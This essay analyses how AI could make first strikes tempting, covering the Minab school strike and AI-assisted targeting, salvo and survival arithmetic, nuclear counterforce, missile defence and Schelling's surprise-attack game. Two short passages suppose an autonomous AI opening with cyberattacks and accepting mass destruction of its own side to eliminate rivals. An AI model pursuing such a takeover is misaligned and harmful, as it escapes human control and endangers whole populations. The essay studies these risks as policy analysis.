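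The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. It is less clear how much the software was at fault. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI was to blame. It added that Claude, the Anthropic language model that works with Maven, helps identify points of interest but "does not directly create targets". These accounts can all be true, because a program can suggest an outdated record and a person can approve it without checking.

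In other explanations, the attackers acted with more intent or were not American. Al Jazeera's *Iran girls' school targeting likely 'deliberate'* (2026) appeared three days after the strike. A United Nations mission later found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, EconoTimes reports. President Trump suggested on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawks, the American cruise missile that struck buildings next to the school. No US official has offered evidence for this, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

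CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* describes a preliminary American assessment, which found that the United States was "likely" responsible but had not meant to hit a school. By June the United States had still not officially admitted causing the deaths, though it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Guards base.

The outdated record is the best-supported explanation. It explains why the building was hit, and accurate weapons aimed at a supposed military site would produce hits that look deliberate. But the evidence about the database comes from officials of the country that probably fired the missiles, and the Pentagon has not released its findings.

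Analysts working from paper files could have made the same error without AI. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such mistakes. In Minab, the information was easy to find because the school had run its own website for years.

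In the model, an outdated entry in a target list has the same effect as a decoy, because it draws a weapon away from a real target. The error is hard for the attacker to notice, since a strike on the wrong building still counts as a target struck. The attacker can therefore believe that its scouting effectiveness is close to 1 when it is lower.

More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. Each check could take longer than that because many teams worked in parallel and had prepared their files in advance, but Feldstein thinks the time left for review was far too short. CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

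An attacker can sometimes check its targets and still fire first. Against the Red force that needs 30 minutes to decide, Blue could take nine minutes instead of one, and its salvo would still land a minute before Red launched. Buildings do not move or fire back, so an attacker could check most of them days before the strike.

### Attacking networks first

If an attacker opens with a cyberattack and follows it with missiles, the cyberattack's effect in the model depends on what it disables. Shutting down Red's air defences lowers its readiness, and blinding its sensors lowers its scouting effectiveness. Locking its launchers removes its striking power, and cutting its communications lengthens the time Red takes to decide.

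Even a short interruption can keep a force from firing. In the timing example, Red decides in 15 minutes and fires before Blue's salvo lands at minute 21. If a network failure delays Red by more than six minutes, Red never fires.

The danger for Blue is that the intrusion fails and warns Red. Suppose four Blue ships face five Red ships from the standard example:

| Result of the network attack | Red ships lost (of 5) | Blue ships lost (of 4) |
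|---|---|---|
| It shuts down Red's defences before Blue fires | 5 | 0 |
| It fails and Red does not notice | 2 | 1.33 |
| It fails and Red, now alert, fires at the same time as Blue | 2 | 4 |

Without the network attack, Blue would strike first and lose 1.33 ships. If every failure alerts Red, the network attack lowers Blue's average losses only when it works more than two thirds of the time. Blue may have trouble judging how likely the attack is to work, because it cannot rehearse it on Red's real systems without risking discovery.

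In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, although nobody was defending it. Military systems often have defenders, and some are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. The political scientist Weisiger treats cyberwar as the most plausible area for AI to do far better than people in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. But he thinks there is no reliable way around an air gap. He also notes that Russia did not disable Ukrainian society, though it had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine.

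An air gap is a strong but imperfect obstacle, because people can carry software across it, knowingly or not. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is generally thought to have spread on removable drives to machines with no internet connection. Fearon accepts that he has no good answer to an AI that could control or extort the people who run a weapons system, but he considers that ability so extreme that it would create larger problems than a first strike.

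Fearon expects damage to command systems to be temporary, so an attacker who wants to remove an enemy's weapons has to follow up with missiles or seize control of the government. This objection is weaker at sea, where the follow-up missiles may already be in flight.

Cyberattacks also make commanders less sure of their own systems, because they can't tell whether an enemy has penetrated them. Fearon thinks this doubt may make each side slightly less willing to attack if both have it. He concedes its conventional forces could gain a great deal, at least in the short run, if one side alone could remove every intrusion from its own networks while disabling the enemy's. He does not know whether that is realistic.

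A network attack is the obvious opening move for an AI acting on its own, because it needs only computers. The AI could disable the enemy's weapons without having any of its own. To keep them disabled, it would need the same follow-up as a state, and it would have to find people or machines to carry it out.

### The case for a decisive AI lead

The best-known argument that an AI lead would win is in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Pimpale credits the series with much of the idea's recent influence on policy. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night. He thinks they could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI might become a lead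 of several decades in weapons.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what such a lead is worth. He puts the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years, in areas such as guided weapons, stealth and sensors. With roughly equal numbers, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

Aschenbrenner expects AI to improve scouting, hacking, drones and warheads, and then to run factories that produce weapons in enormous numbers. That would improve nearly every term in the disarming ratio, so the floor of w/β, which limits the gain from better sensing alone, does not rebut his argument. If each Blue ship had perfect information, complete surprise and 30 accurate missiles, one Blue ship could disarm ten Red ones.

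The Gulf War is weaker evidence for the advantage of striking first than for the advantage of superiority in general. The ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing, and Iraq was still firing ballistic missiles from mobile launchers in the last week of the war. The coalition had finished building its weapons before the war began. Aschenbrenner's other example is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which he says the defenders stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles. Iran's ballistic missile salvo that October was much more successful.

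Aschenbrenner accepts that frictions could slow things down, but thinks a billion superintelligent scientists would overcome most of them within years. He adds that if AI improves itself quickly enough, a lead of months could be decisive, since AI might go from human level to far beyond it in that time. Amadori and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this view, which is that once AI does most AI research, the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's and the gap keeps growing.

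Pimpale doubts that the gap would open so fast. He extrapolates from current language models and expects growth to superintelligence to take months to years, with several projects advancing at once. That makes a decisive lead less likely. Theft could also close the gap. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, unless American laboratories improved their security.

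### The case against

Weisiger grants that advanced AI would bring real military advantages, but he thinks people overestimate its cleverness and speed. He discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

He argues that even a perfect planner sometimes loses, because enemies in war learn to be unpredictable. The success of Germany's 1940 invasion of France depended on deception, and the invasion could have ended in disaster if the Allies had recognised the plan sooner. An AI might have found the best plan available, but it would still have been a gamble. A new military AI might also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

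On speed, Weisiger points to Ukraine, where each improvement in drones has led to new jamming equipment and protective nets. A system that gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target, so using AI well would require constantly replacing drones and other equipment. The rate of resupply would limit the army with the better AI.

These arguments apply better to a long war than to a first strike. Ukraine and Russia could adapt because both survived the opening attacks. If Blue's first salvo disarms Red, Red has no time to invent a countermeasure. The objection holds only if Red prepared before the attack or if enough of its force survives to keep fighting, as Iran's did.

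Most of the countermeasures Fearon lists are things a defender can do in advance, such as using decoys, isolating its control systems, and choosing its movements at random. If a general picks a route by flipping a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out.

If Red randomises its movements, Blue can't predict them, but good enough sensors can still find the ships once they sail. Red is then safe only if it moves again before Blue's missiles arrive. Decoys protect Red better because they keep working while Blue is watching. In the standard example, Blue might believe its scouting is perfect and send five ships to disarm Red's four. If each Red ship has one convincing decoy, half of Blue's 20 missiles go to the decoys. Red stops 8 of the remaining 10 and loses two thirds of a ship. Its remaining force fires back about 13 missiles, and Blue, which expected no losses,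 loses 1.1 ships.

An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that AI could help the side that hides as much as the side that searches, for example by adding false images to a satellite feed. It predicts that a decisive lead in this contest would be short-lived and hard to measure at the time. If so, an attacker would have to guess its own scouting effectiveness, and the decoy example shows how damaging a wrong guess can be.

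Defenders don't always use the countermeasures they have. Israel's preparations for the Styx missile worked at Latakia, but Iran left most of its main warships in port eight months after Israel bombed the country. So even if a defence is possible, a first strike may still succeed.

Fearon also doubts that an attacker could ever be confident of success in a very complex strike, because thousands of steps would have to go right and nobody can test the whole plan beforehand. The difficulty grows with the number and variety of targets, so it is greatest for strikes on nuclear forces, his main concern. An attack by five ships on four in a known area is much simpler, and commanders can practise most of it.

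For conventional war, Fearon guesses that AI would favour the defender, because an army taking territory has to cross open ground where better sensors can find it. That reasoning does not carry over easily to missile fleets, which can attack without crossing open ground. Fearon worries that China could use AI-assisted targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Those forces are already vulnerable to missiles, and he thinks much depends on whether they have time to adapt.

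A successful strike might still not give the attacker a decisive strategic advantage, which Pimpale defines as the ability and political will to stop every rival from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. Weisiger notes that the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the governments it wanted. An attacker that disarmed a rival would also have to keep it from rearming, which the United States and Israel have not managed with Iran's missiles.

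## Applying the arithmetic to nuclear forces

A defence against conventional missiles can let some through and still succeed. The United Arab Emirates did not intercept 14 of the Iranian ballistic missiles it had detected by 3 March. If those had carried nuclear warheads, even a few of them could have destroyed cities.

A state planning a nuclear first strike therefore has to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons. Strategists call an attack on those weapons a counterforce strike, and they call the ability to hit back after one a second-strike capability. While two rivals both have that ability, neither can attack without suffering devastating damage, which is called mutual assured destruction. The attacker needs to know the chance that no weapons survive, but the disarming ratio is based on averages, and a force sized by it has only about even odds of complete success.

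### The chance that nothing survives

Suppose the defender spreads its weapons over N targets, such as silos, submarines and mobile launchers. The attacker finds and destroys each target with probability q, and its success or failure against one does not affect the odds against the others. Then:

Chance that no target survives = q^N

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance that none of 10 survives | Chance that none of 100 survives | Average survivors out of 100 |
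|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each target has a better than even chance of destroying all of 10 targets, but almost no chance of destroying all of 100. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100, it would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each one.

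According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 indicated that, under generous assumptions, the United States might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each silo, the chance of destroying them all would have been about 25 per cent.

The hardest targets have the most influence on the result. Suppose the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of the 90 targets in known places, and a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of the other ten, which are hidden. The chance that nothing survives is 32 per cent. Perfect attacks on the 90 known targets would raise it only to 35 per cent, while 99 per cent success against the hidden ten would raise it to 83 per cent. Firing more weapons doesn't help against a target the attacker has not found. An attacker that finds 95 per cent of the hidden targets can't destroy more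 than 95 per cent of them on average.

Some survivors also matter far more than others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so one survivor would probably be enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory. If the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one escapes.

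### Peacetime and crisis

The number of hidden targets depends on when the attack comes. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, used a simple model of a nuclear exchange and found that the United States could conceivably disarm both Russia and China. Podvig (2006), in *Speaking of nuclear primacy*, objected that this result required a surprise attack in peacetime. Soviet and Russian planners had always assumed that a period of tension would come first and give them time to disperse their forces.

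Podvig thought Russia might have as few as 150 land-based missiles by the end of that decade, about half of them mobile. He cited some evidence that no more than a quarter of the mobile missiles, or about 19 of 75, were meant to be in the field in peacetime. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each missile in the field would destroy all 19 about 38 per cent of the time. If Russia had dispersed all 75, the figure would be 2 per cent.

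Lieber and Press replied that their finding concerned Russia's peacetime posture, and that experts had told them Russia sometimes had no mobile missiles on patrol. Podvig mainly answered that nobody would launch a surprise attack in peacetime, so the two sides disagreed less about the arithmetic than about whether such an attack was realistic.

Other estimates are very different. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* estimated that about 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads and about 990 to 1,500 American ones would survive. Such figures depend partly on how many submarines and launchers the estimate assumes were away from their bases.

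### When failures are linked

The formula assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. A fault common to many of the attacks changes the odds a great deal, even if the average result stays the same. Here are three strikes on 100 targets:

| How the attacks are linked | Average survivors | Chance that none survive | Chance that most survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each succeeds 95% of the time, independently | 5 | 0.6% | Almost zero |
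| A shared system works 95% of the time. Each attack then succeeds 99% of the time, but only 20% if the system fails | 5 | 35% | 5% |
| A shared system works 95% of the time. All attacks then succeed, but none do if it fails | 5 | 95% | 5% |

As with the linked missiles described earlier, extreme outcomes become more likely. The attacker has a better chance of complete success, but also a greater chance of facing most of the enemy's arsenal.

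*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) distinguishes two kinds of error in a Soviet strike on American missile silos. If errors vary at random from one warhead to the next, an attack with 2,000 warheads is like 2,000 rolls of a die, and the total will be close to the average. If one error affects a whole group of warheads, the group counts as a single roll. With fewer rolls, results far from the average are more likely. Two dice, for example, come up two or twelve one time in 18.

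Bunn and Tsipis argued that an attacker would consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the expected one. Simple calculations suggested that the Soviet Union could destroy nearly 90 per cent of American land-based missiles. After allowing for unreliable missiles and other uncertainties, Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half.

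Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so a new way of detecting submarines could threaten its whole force at once. A state with three kinds of weapon that share no weakness is harder to disarm. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding a way to destroy all the weapons of any one kind, it has an 86 per cent chance of finding ways to destroy all three kinds, which leaves a 14 per cent chance that at least one whole kind survives.

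Communications are another possible shared weakness, because weapons that survive are useless if nobody can order their launch. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that only the president can order an American nuclear launch, as far as the public knows. Killing the president could therefore prevent a launch, at least until a successor takes over. They expect a state that feared such an attack to give more people launch authority or build systems that fire automatically.

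Some states have prepared for an attack on their communications. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. Winter-Levy also cites Perimeter, a Soviet system that he says was designed to retaliate automatically if its data indicated that the national leadership had been destroyed. A comment under Podvig's post disputes this, saying that Perimeter was a way of sending launch orders and that a fully automatic version was probably never deployed. Either version would make an attack on communications less reliable as a way to prevent retaliation.

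An attacker that relies on one AI system to pick out mobile launchers across a whole country can create a shared weakness of its own, because a disguise that fools the system once may fool it everywhere. Israel's countermeasures similarly defeated all 52 Styx missiles in 1973. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may help deception more than detection and act as a "fog of war machine".

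### Launching on warning

The defender may not wait to be hit. Under a policy of launch on warning, it fires when its sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed. If L is the chance that it manages this, then:

Chance of no reply = (1 − L) × q^N

If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying everything on the ground, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the defender fires in time, the attacker has an 81 per cent chance of avoiding a reply. A defender that fires in time may launch most of its force, which is much worse for the attacker than missing one or two targets.

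Pimpale estimates that leaders would need 15 minutes or more to assess an attack and order a reply, while some weapons could reach their targets in under 10. By the timing rule in the previous section, Blue's missiles would land before Red could order a reply. The comparison assumes Red's leaders are not already expecting an attack. The timing also matters less for submarines at sea, which can reply later because the attacker does not know where they are.

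*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the argument that shorter warning times make a first strike more likely to succeed, and that automation could help the defender avoid missing an attack. Most scholars reject automating the launch decision as too dangerous. RAND describes how events other than an attack could produce convincing signs of a launch on both satellites and radar. A defender that raises L may therefore also raise the chance of firing by mistake. Horowitz (2026) expects states confident in their second strike to be less likely to adopt AI in ways that could speed up escalation.

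### Missile defence

Missile defence gives the attacker a second chance to stop a weapon that its strike missed. Suppose each surviving target fires one missile with a single warhead, and the defences stop each missile with probability d. The chance that nothing gets through becomes:

(1 − (1 − q) × (1 − d))^N

With 100 missiles to begin with, the odds are:

| Chance of stopping each missile | With no first strike | After a strike that destroys each target 95% of the time |
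|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | Almost zero | 8% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 61% |
| 99% | 37% | 95% |

A strike and a defence that would each fail alone can have a fair chance of succeeding together. This is why Pimpale says that missile defence makes the whole plan viable. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, likewise argues that a state is unlikely to destroy every enemy weapon but might destroy enough for its defences to stop the rest.

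The result depends heavily on how many warheads each surviving missile carries. If each missile has ten warheads and the defences stop each warhead 90 per cent of the time, the 61 per cent falls to about 4 per cent. These percentages assume an unlimited supply of interceptors, which real defences do not have.

Pimpale gives the United States 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Against five missiles with single warheads and no decoys, it could fire at least eight interceptors at each missile and have a more than 99 per cent chance of stopping all five. If each warhead came with nine identical-looking decoys, the 44 interceptors would face 50 objects, and the chance of stopping all five warheads would fall to about 3 per cent. Against the 200 warheads of a single submarine, the interceptors would stop about 24. These figures assume that the interceptors don't share a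 fault.

### The case that AI could make a disarming strike practical

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a "strategic monopoly", in which one state's lead in AI overturns the nuclear balance, for example through a missile defence good enough to remove a rival's ability to strike back. It distinguishes this from weapons, such as AI-enabled cyberweapons, that could give a state great advantages without cancelling its rival's nuclear deterrent.

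Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains in a June 2026 article for the website AI Frontiers how a large lead might produce such a monopoly. The attacker must keep its rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that all of this is physically possible but that cost has prevented it. By the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research and development could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten.

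His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses a spending race. If AI lowers the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, it makes sense to build more interceptors.

In this example the price of an interceptor falls by a factor of 100. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success, stopping a missile 95 per cent of the time takes four interceptors, which cost $4 million. Decoys would raise the cost further.

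The costs Pimpale cites make even a tenfold reduction hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales about 21 to 22 per cent. Producing what they sell takes the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by about two thirds to four fifths.

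Pimpale thinks some of that is possible, because production includes office work and expensive components. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He does not assume better robots, which could lower costs further. The forecast is therefore not absurd, but it depends on savings in factories as well as in design offices.

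Pimpale considers only the United States and China capable of attempting this, and estimates that either would need two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI. Its rival could use those years to build more missiles or raise its level of alert. He expects the leader to respond faster and more cheaply, so that each new silo costs the rival more than it costs the leader to counter it.

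*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more sceptical about China, which has its own AI industry and could use the time to improve its forces. The post describes Russia as more exposed, because it has little ability to compete in AI, and the smaller nuclear powers as the most exposed. The survival formula supports the last point, since a 95 per cent chance of destroying each target gives a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of them if there are ten, and a 0.6 per cent chance if there are 100.

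### Ten years of progress in one

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

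Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a prediction. They report no confirmed breakthrough in the materials that might make such sensing practical, and say there is no sound way to project AI's effect on science. But they warn that plans based on past rates of progress are less cautious than they look. Three NATO countries and Russia treat the difficulty of finding their submarines as a central part of nuclear deterrence. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, warns that an AI-enhanced system able to locate them reliably might erode confidence in a state's ability to retaliate, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

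Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. If that forecast assumes ordinary progress, research moving ten times as fast would make 20 years of progress in two. Faster research could also help states make submarines quieter and decoys more convincing, and nothing in the scenario implies that only the side searching for submarines would benefit. The acceleration is most dangerous if one state has it and its rivals do not.

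Speed also matters because submarines take many years to replace. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI creates an advantage faster than other states can adapt. If so, a rival could be vulnerable for a time even if it eventually recovers. He notes that rivals would see a state building a huge missile defence, but might not notice if it greatly improved its analysis of data it already collects.

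### Why near-certainty may be out of reach

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, accept that AI could help a state find weapons, break into networks and improve missile defence. Their main objection, which Fearon also raises, is that an attacker has to be almost certain of success and can't rehearse the attack. Testing malicious software on the rival's real nuclear networks might look like the start of a war, and a simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of those secret systems.

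By the survival formula, an attacker that wants a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 targets needs a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one. To be 95 per cent confident of that reliability through testing alone, it would need more than 5,800 successes in a row. Even that many would not rule out a shared fault that appeared only in the real attack.

The objection is stronger for the strike than for the search. A state can check in peacetime whether it is tracking its rival's submarines, and Winter-Levy says the United States was fairly good at this for part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s. But the United States could never have destroyed the entire Soviet force, and a rival can save decoys and jamming for a crisis. Better AI might make an attacker more certain of finding the weapons but leave it unsure what would happen after launch.

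80000_Hours (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, sums up their view using a first strike that is 95 per cent effective, meaning that it destroys 95 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal. The surviving 5 per cent can still do vast damage to the United States, so most leaders would not take the gamble. If the arsenal had 300 warheads, 15 would survive. People may also use the figure for the chance of destroying the whole arsenal, which is a different gamble because it leaves a one-in-20 chance that some or all of the 300 survive.

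Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer its rivals, partly for ethical and political reasons. The precedent is imperfect, because the United States had few bombs for much of that time. But a leader today would have to order hundreds or thousands of nuclear launches while relying on an AI system to have found all of the rival's weapons.

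### How much retaliation is acceptable

The analysis so far has counted a strike as a failure if even one enemy weapon survives, but not every strategist agrees. Winter-Levy describes a school of thought called damage limitation, whose supporters think losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The United States has long had a policy of threatening an enemy's nuclear forces for this reason, though most academic specialists think that even 10 per cent of a large arsenal would be devastating.

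The choice changes the odds more than most improvements in technology would. Suppose again that each of 100 targets carries one warhead and the attacker destroys each target 95 per cent of the time:

| Most surviving warheads the attacker would accept | Chance of staying within that limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 99% |

An attacker willing to be hit by ten nuclear warheads in retaliation is almost sure to be hit by no more than ten, even with no improvement in its weapons. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian states, and states already at war, may be more willing to accept such losses.

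A comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* applies this to an AI acting for itself. An AI could keep copies of itself in many places and restore them after a war, so it might accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side if that eliminated its enemy. The post's author agreed that an attacker needs a smaller lead before it will strike if it can rebuild easily and cares mainly about the long run. An AI would still depend on power stations, chip factories and machines to maintain them, and nuclear retaliation could destroy all of these and the people who run them.

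## Working out when the advantage tempts either side to attack

A government that could strike first has to judge whether the strike would work and also guess what its rival will do, because waiting is dangerous if the rival may strike. An advantage in going first can therefore endanger both sides, even the one with the larger advantage.

### A game between two fleets

In the four-against-four battle, a Blue first strike puts 2.67 Red ships out of action, and Blue stops every missile that the remaining Red ships fire back. If both sides strike at once, each loses 2.67 ships. Suppose each government scores the result as the enemy's losses minus its own, and subtracts a further penalty, c, for any war. This penalty covers harms outside the battle, such as civilian deaths, lost trade and later fighting. It is measured in ships, so a c of 4 means that a government considers these harms as bad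 as losing its whole fleet.

Blue's score comes first in each cell:

| | Red waits | Red strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue waits | 0, 0 | −2.67 − c, 2.67 − c |
| Blue strikes | 2.67 − c, −2.67 − c | −c, −c |

If Red is going to strike anyway, Blue loses 2.67 ships whatever it does, but by striking too it destroys 2.67 in return. If Red is going to wait, Blue destroys 2.67 ships for nothing, but pays for a war it could have avoided. Striking therefore gains Blue 2.67 in both cases, and costs it c only if Red would have waited. If p is the chance that Red strikes, Blue does better to strike when:

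c < 2.67 / (1 − p)

| Chance that Red strikes | Blue does better to strike if the cost of war is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.67 |
| 25% | 3.56 |
| 50% | 5.33 |
| 75% | 10.67 |
| 90% | 26.67 |

If Blue thinks there is an even chance that Red will attack, it will accept twice the cost of war. If c is 4, Blue waits as long as it thinks the chance of a Red strike is below one third.

When c is below 2.67, each side does better by striking, whatever the other does. Both therefore strike and score −c, although both would have scored zero by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 2.67, there are two stable outcomes. Both sides wait if each expects the other to wait, and both strike if each expects an attack, so the same fleets and costs can lead to peace or war.

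A better weapon can leave its owner worse off. Suppose the cost of war, c, is 3, so neither side strikes unless it thinks the chance of being attacked is at least 11 per cent. Blue then adds a fifth missile to each ship. A Blue first strike would now destroy all four Red ships, and this gain of 4 exceeds the cost of war, so Blue does better to strike even if it is certain that Red would wait. Red can work this out and has to strike as well. When both strike, Red loses four ships and Blue loses 2.67. After the cost of war, Blue's score is −1.67, compared with zero when there was peace before the improvement. Blue would do better to give up the extra missiles, provided Red could see that it had done so.

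Some of the temptation comes from counting Red's losses as Blue's gains. If Blue cared only about its own ships, it would never attack when it expected Red to wait. It might still attack if it feared a Red strike and thought its own salvo could land before Red fired, because it would save the 2.67 ships that Red would have destroyed. Blue then does better to strike when c is below 2.67p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that Red attacks. If c is 4, p must be above 60 per cent.

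### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed a game with the same structure in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The paper opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks he is.

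Schelling gave peace a value of 1, a simultaneous attack a value of 0, and a successful surprise attack a value of h to the attacker and −h to the victim. The fleet game is the same as his if h = 2.67/c. His condition for peace, that each side's chance of attacking stays below 1 − h, then becomes the formula above.

He wanted to know whether a small suspicion could grow with each round of guessing what the other side was thinking. He gave each side a publicly known chance of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality, and set h at 0.5, which corresponds to a c of 5.33. If both sides have a 20 per cent chance, they wait. If both have an 80 per cent chance, they attack. If one has an 80 per cent chance and the other 20, the side with the 20 per cent chance attacks in self-defence, and the other side, knowing this, attacks too.

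In this version, either the known risk is large enough to justify an attack, or it is too small and both sides can see that it is. Fear therefore does not build in stages as each side second-guesses the other.

The risk of attack grows when people act out of nervousness or rely on imperfect warning systems. A radar crew may miss an attack because it mistakes a bomber for a seagull, or start a war because it makes the opposite mistake. If the crew requires less evidence before raising the alarm, it will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. A side that fears attack will accept more false alarms, which gives its rival more reason to fear attack and to accept more false alarms too.

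Suppose each side starts with a 5 per cent chance of attacking by accident, and its extra alertness adds half of the other side's chance to its own. Both chances settle at 10 per cent. If alertness adds nine tenths of the other side's chance, both settle at 50 per cent. With c at 4, 50 per cent is above the one-third limit, so both sides have a reason to attack on purpose.

Schelling therefore argues that a side may benefit from limiting its own ability to surprise its enemy, or from paying for the enemy's warning system. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. He adds that some improvements in warning systems increase the danger, because they make it worthwhile to tolerate more false alarms.

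### Forces that survive

The 2.67 in the formula is what a side gains by striking. If the victim's surviving ships could disable some of the striker's ships, the gain would fall by the number disabled. When the reply does as much damage as the strike, the gain is zero and neither side has a reason to attack, however likely it thinks the other is to attack.

Better defences also reduce the temptation to strike first. Against ships that stop 95 per cent of 16 missiles, striking first was worth only 0.27 ships. With c at 4 and salvoes of no more than 16 missiles, a side would have to be about 93 per cent sure that the other would attack before striking first became the better choice.

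Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. He thought the balance was stable only if both sides had a second-strike capability, so protecting weapons mattered more for deterrence than protecting cities. A defence with an even chance of saving Chicago from a nuclear bomb would be discouraging, but one that saved a large share of the bombers could be enough to deter an attack. He reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

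He also worked out how many missiles an attacker would need if the defender had to keep 100 for an adequate reply, and each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying one on the ground:

| Defender's missiles | Missiles needed to leave 100 | Attacking missiles per defending missile |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | 800 | 2 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 3 |

Larger arsenals on both sides therefore make a disarming strike harder, though Schelling warned that the example was too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races.

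The example does not carry over to warships because it assumes that an attacking missile destroys at most one enemy missile, and that 100 survivors are enough to deter an attacker of any size. A missile-armed ship can disable more than one enemy ship, and a larger fleet can stop a larger reply. When eight ships of the standard type strike eight others first, they disable 5.33 and stop the entire reply. With c at 4, each fleet of eight would do better to strike even if it felt safe from attack, while fleets of four would wait. Adding ships to both sides makes this balance less stable, so the remedy is to make ships tougher, better defended or harder to find.

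### Computing centres as targets

Companies train the most capable AI systems in large computing centres. A centre cannot move, and satellites can see it, so an attacker's scouting effectiveness against it is close to 1. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that nobody can currently defend centres above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. If a lead in AI brings great military power, much of that power depends on a few fragile buildings. Hughes found the same combination of power and fragility unstable in warships.

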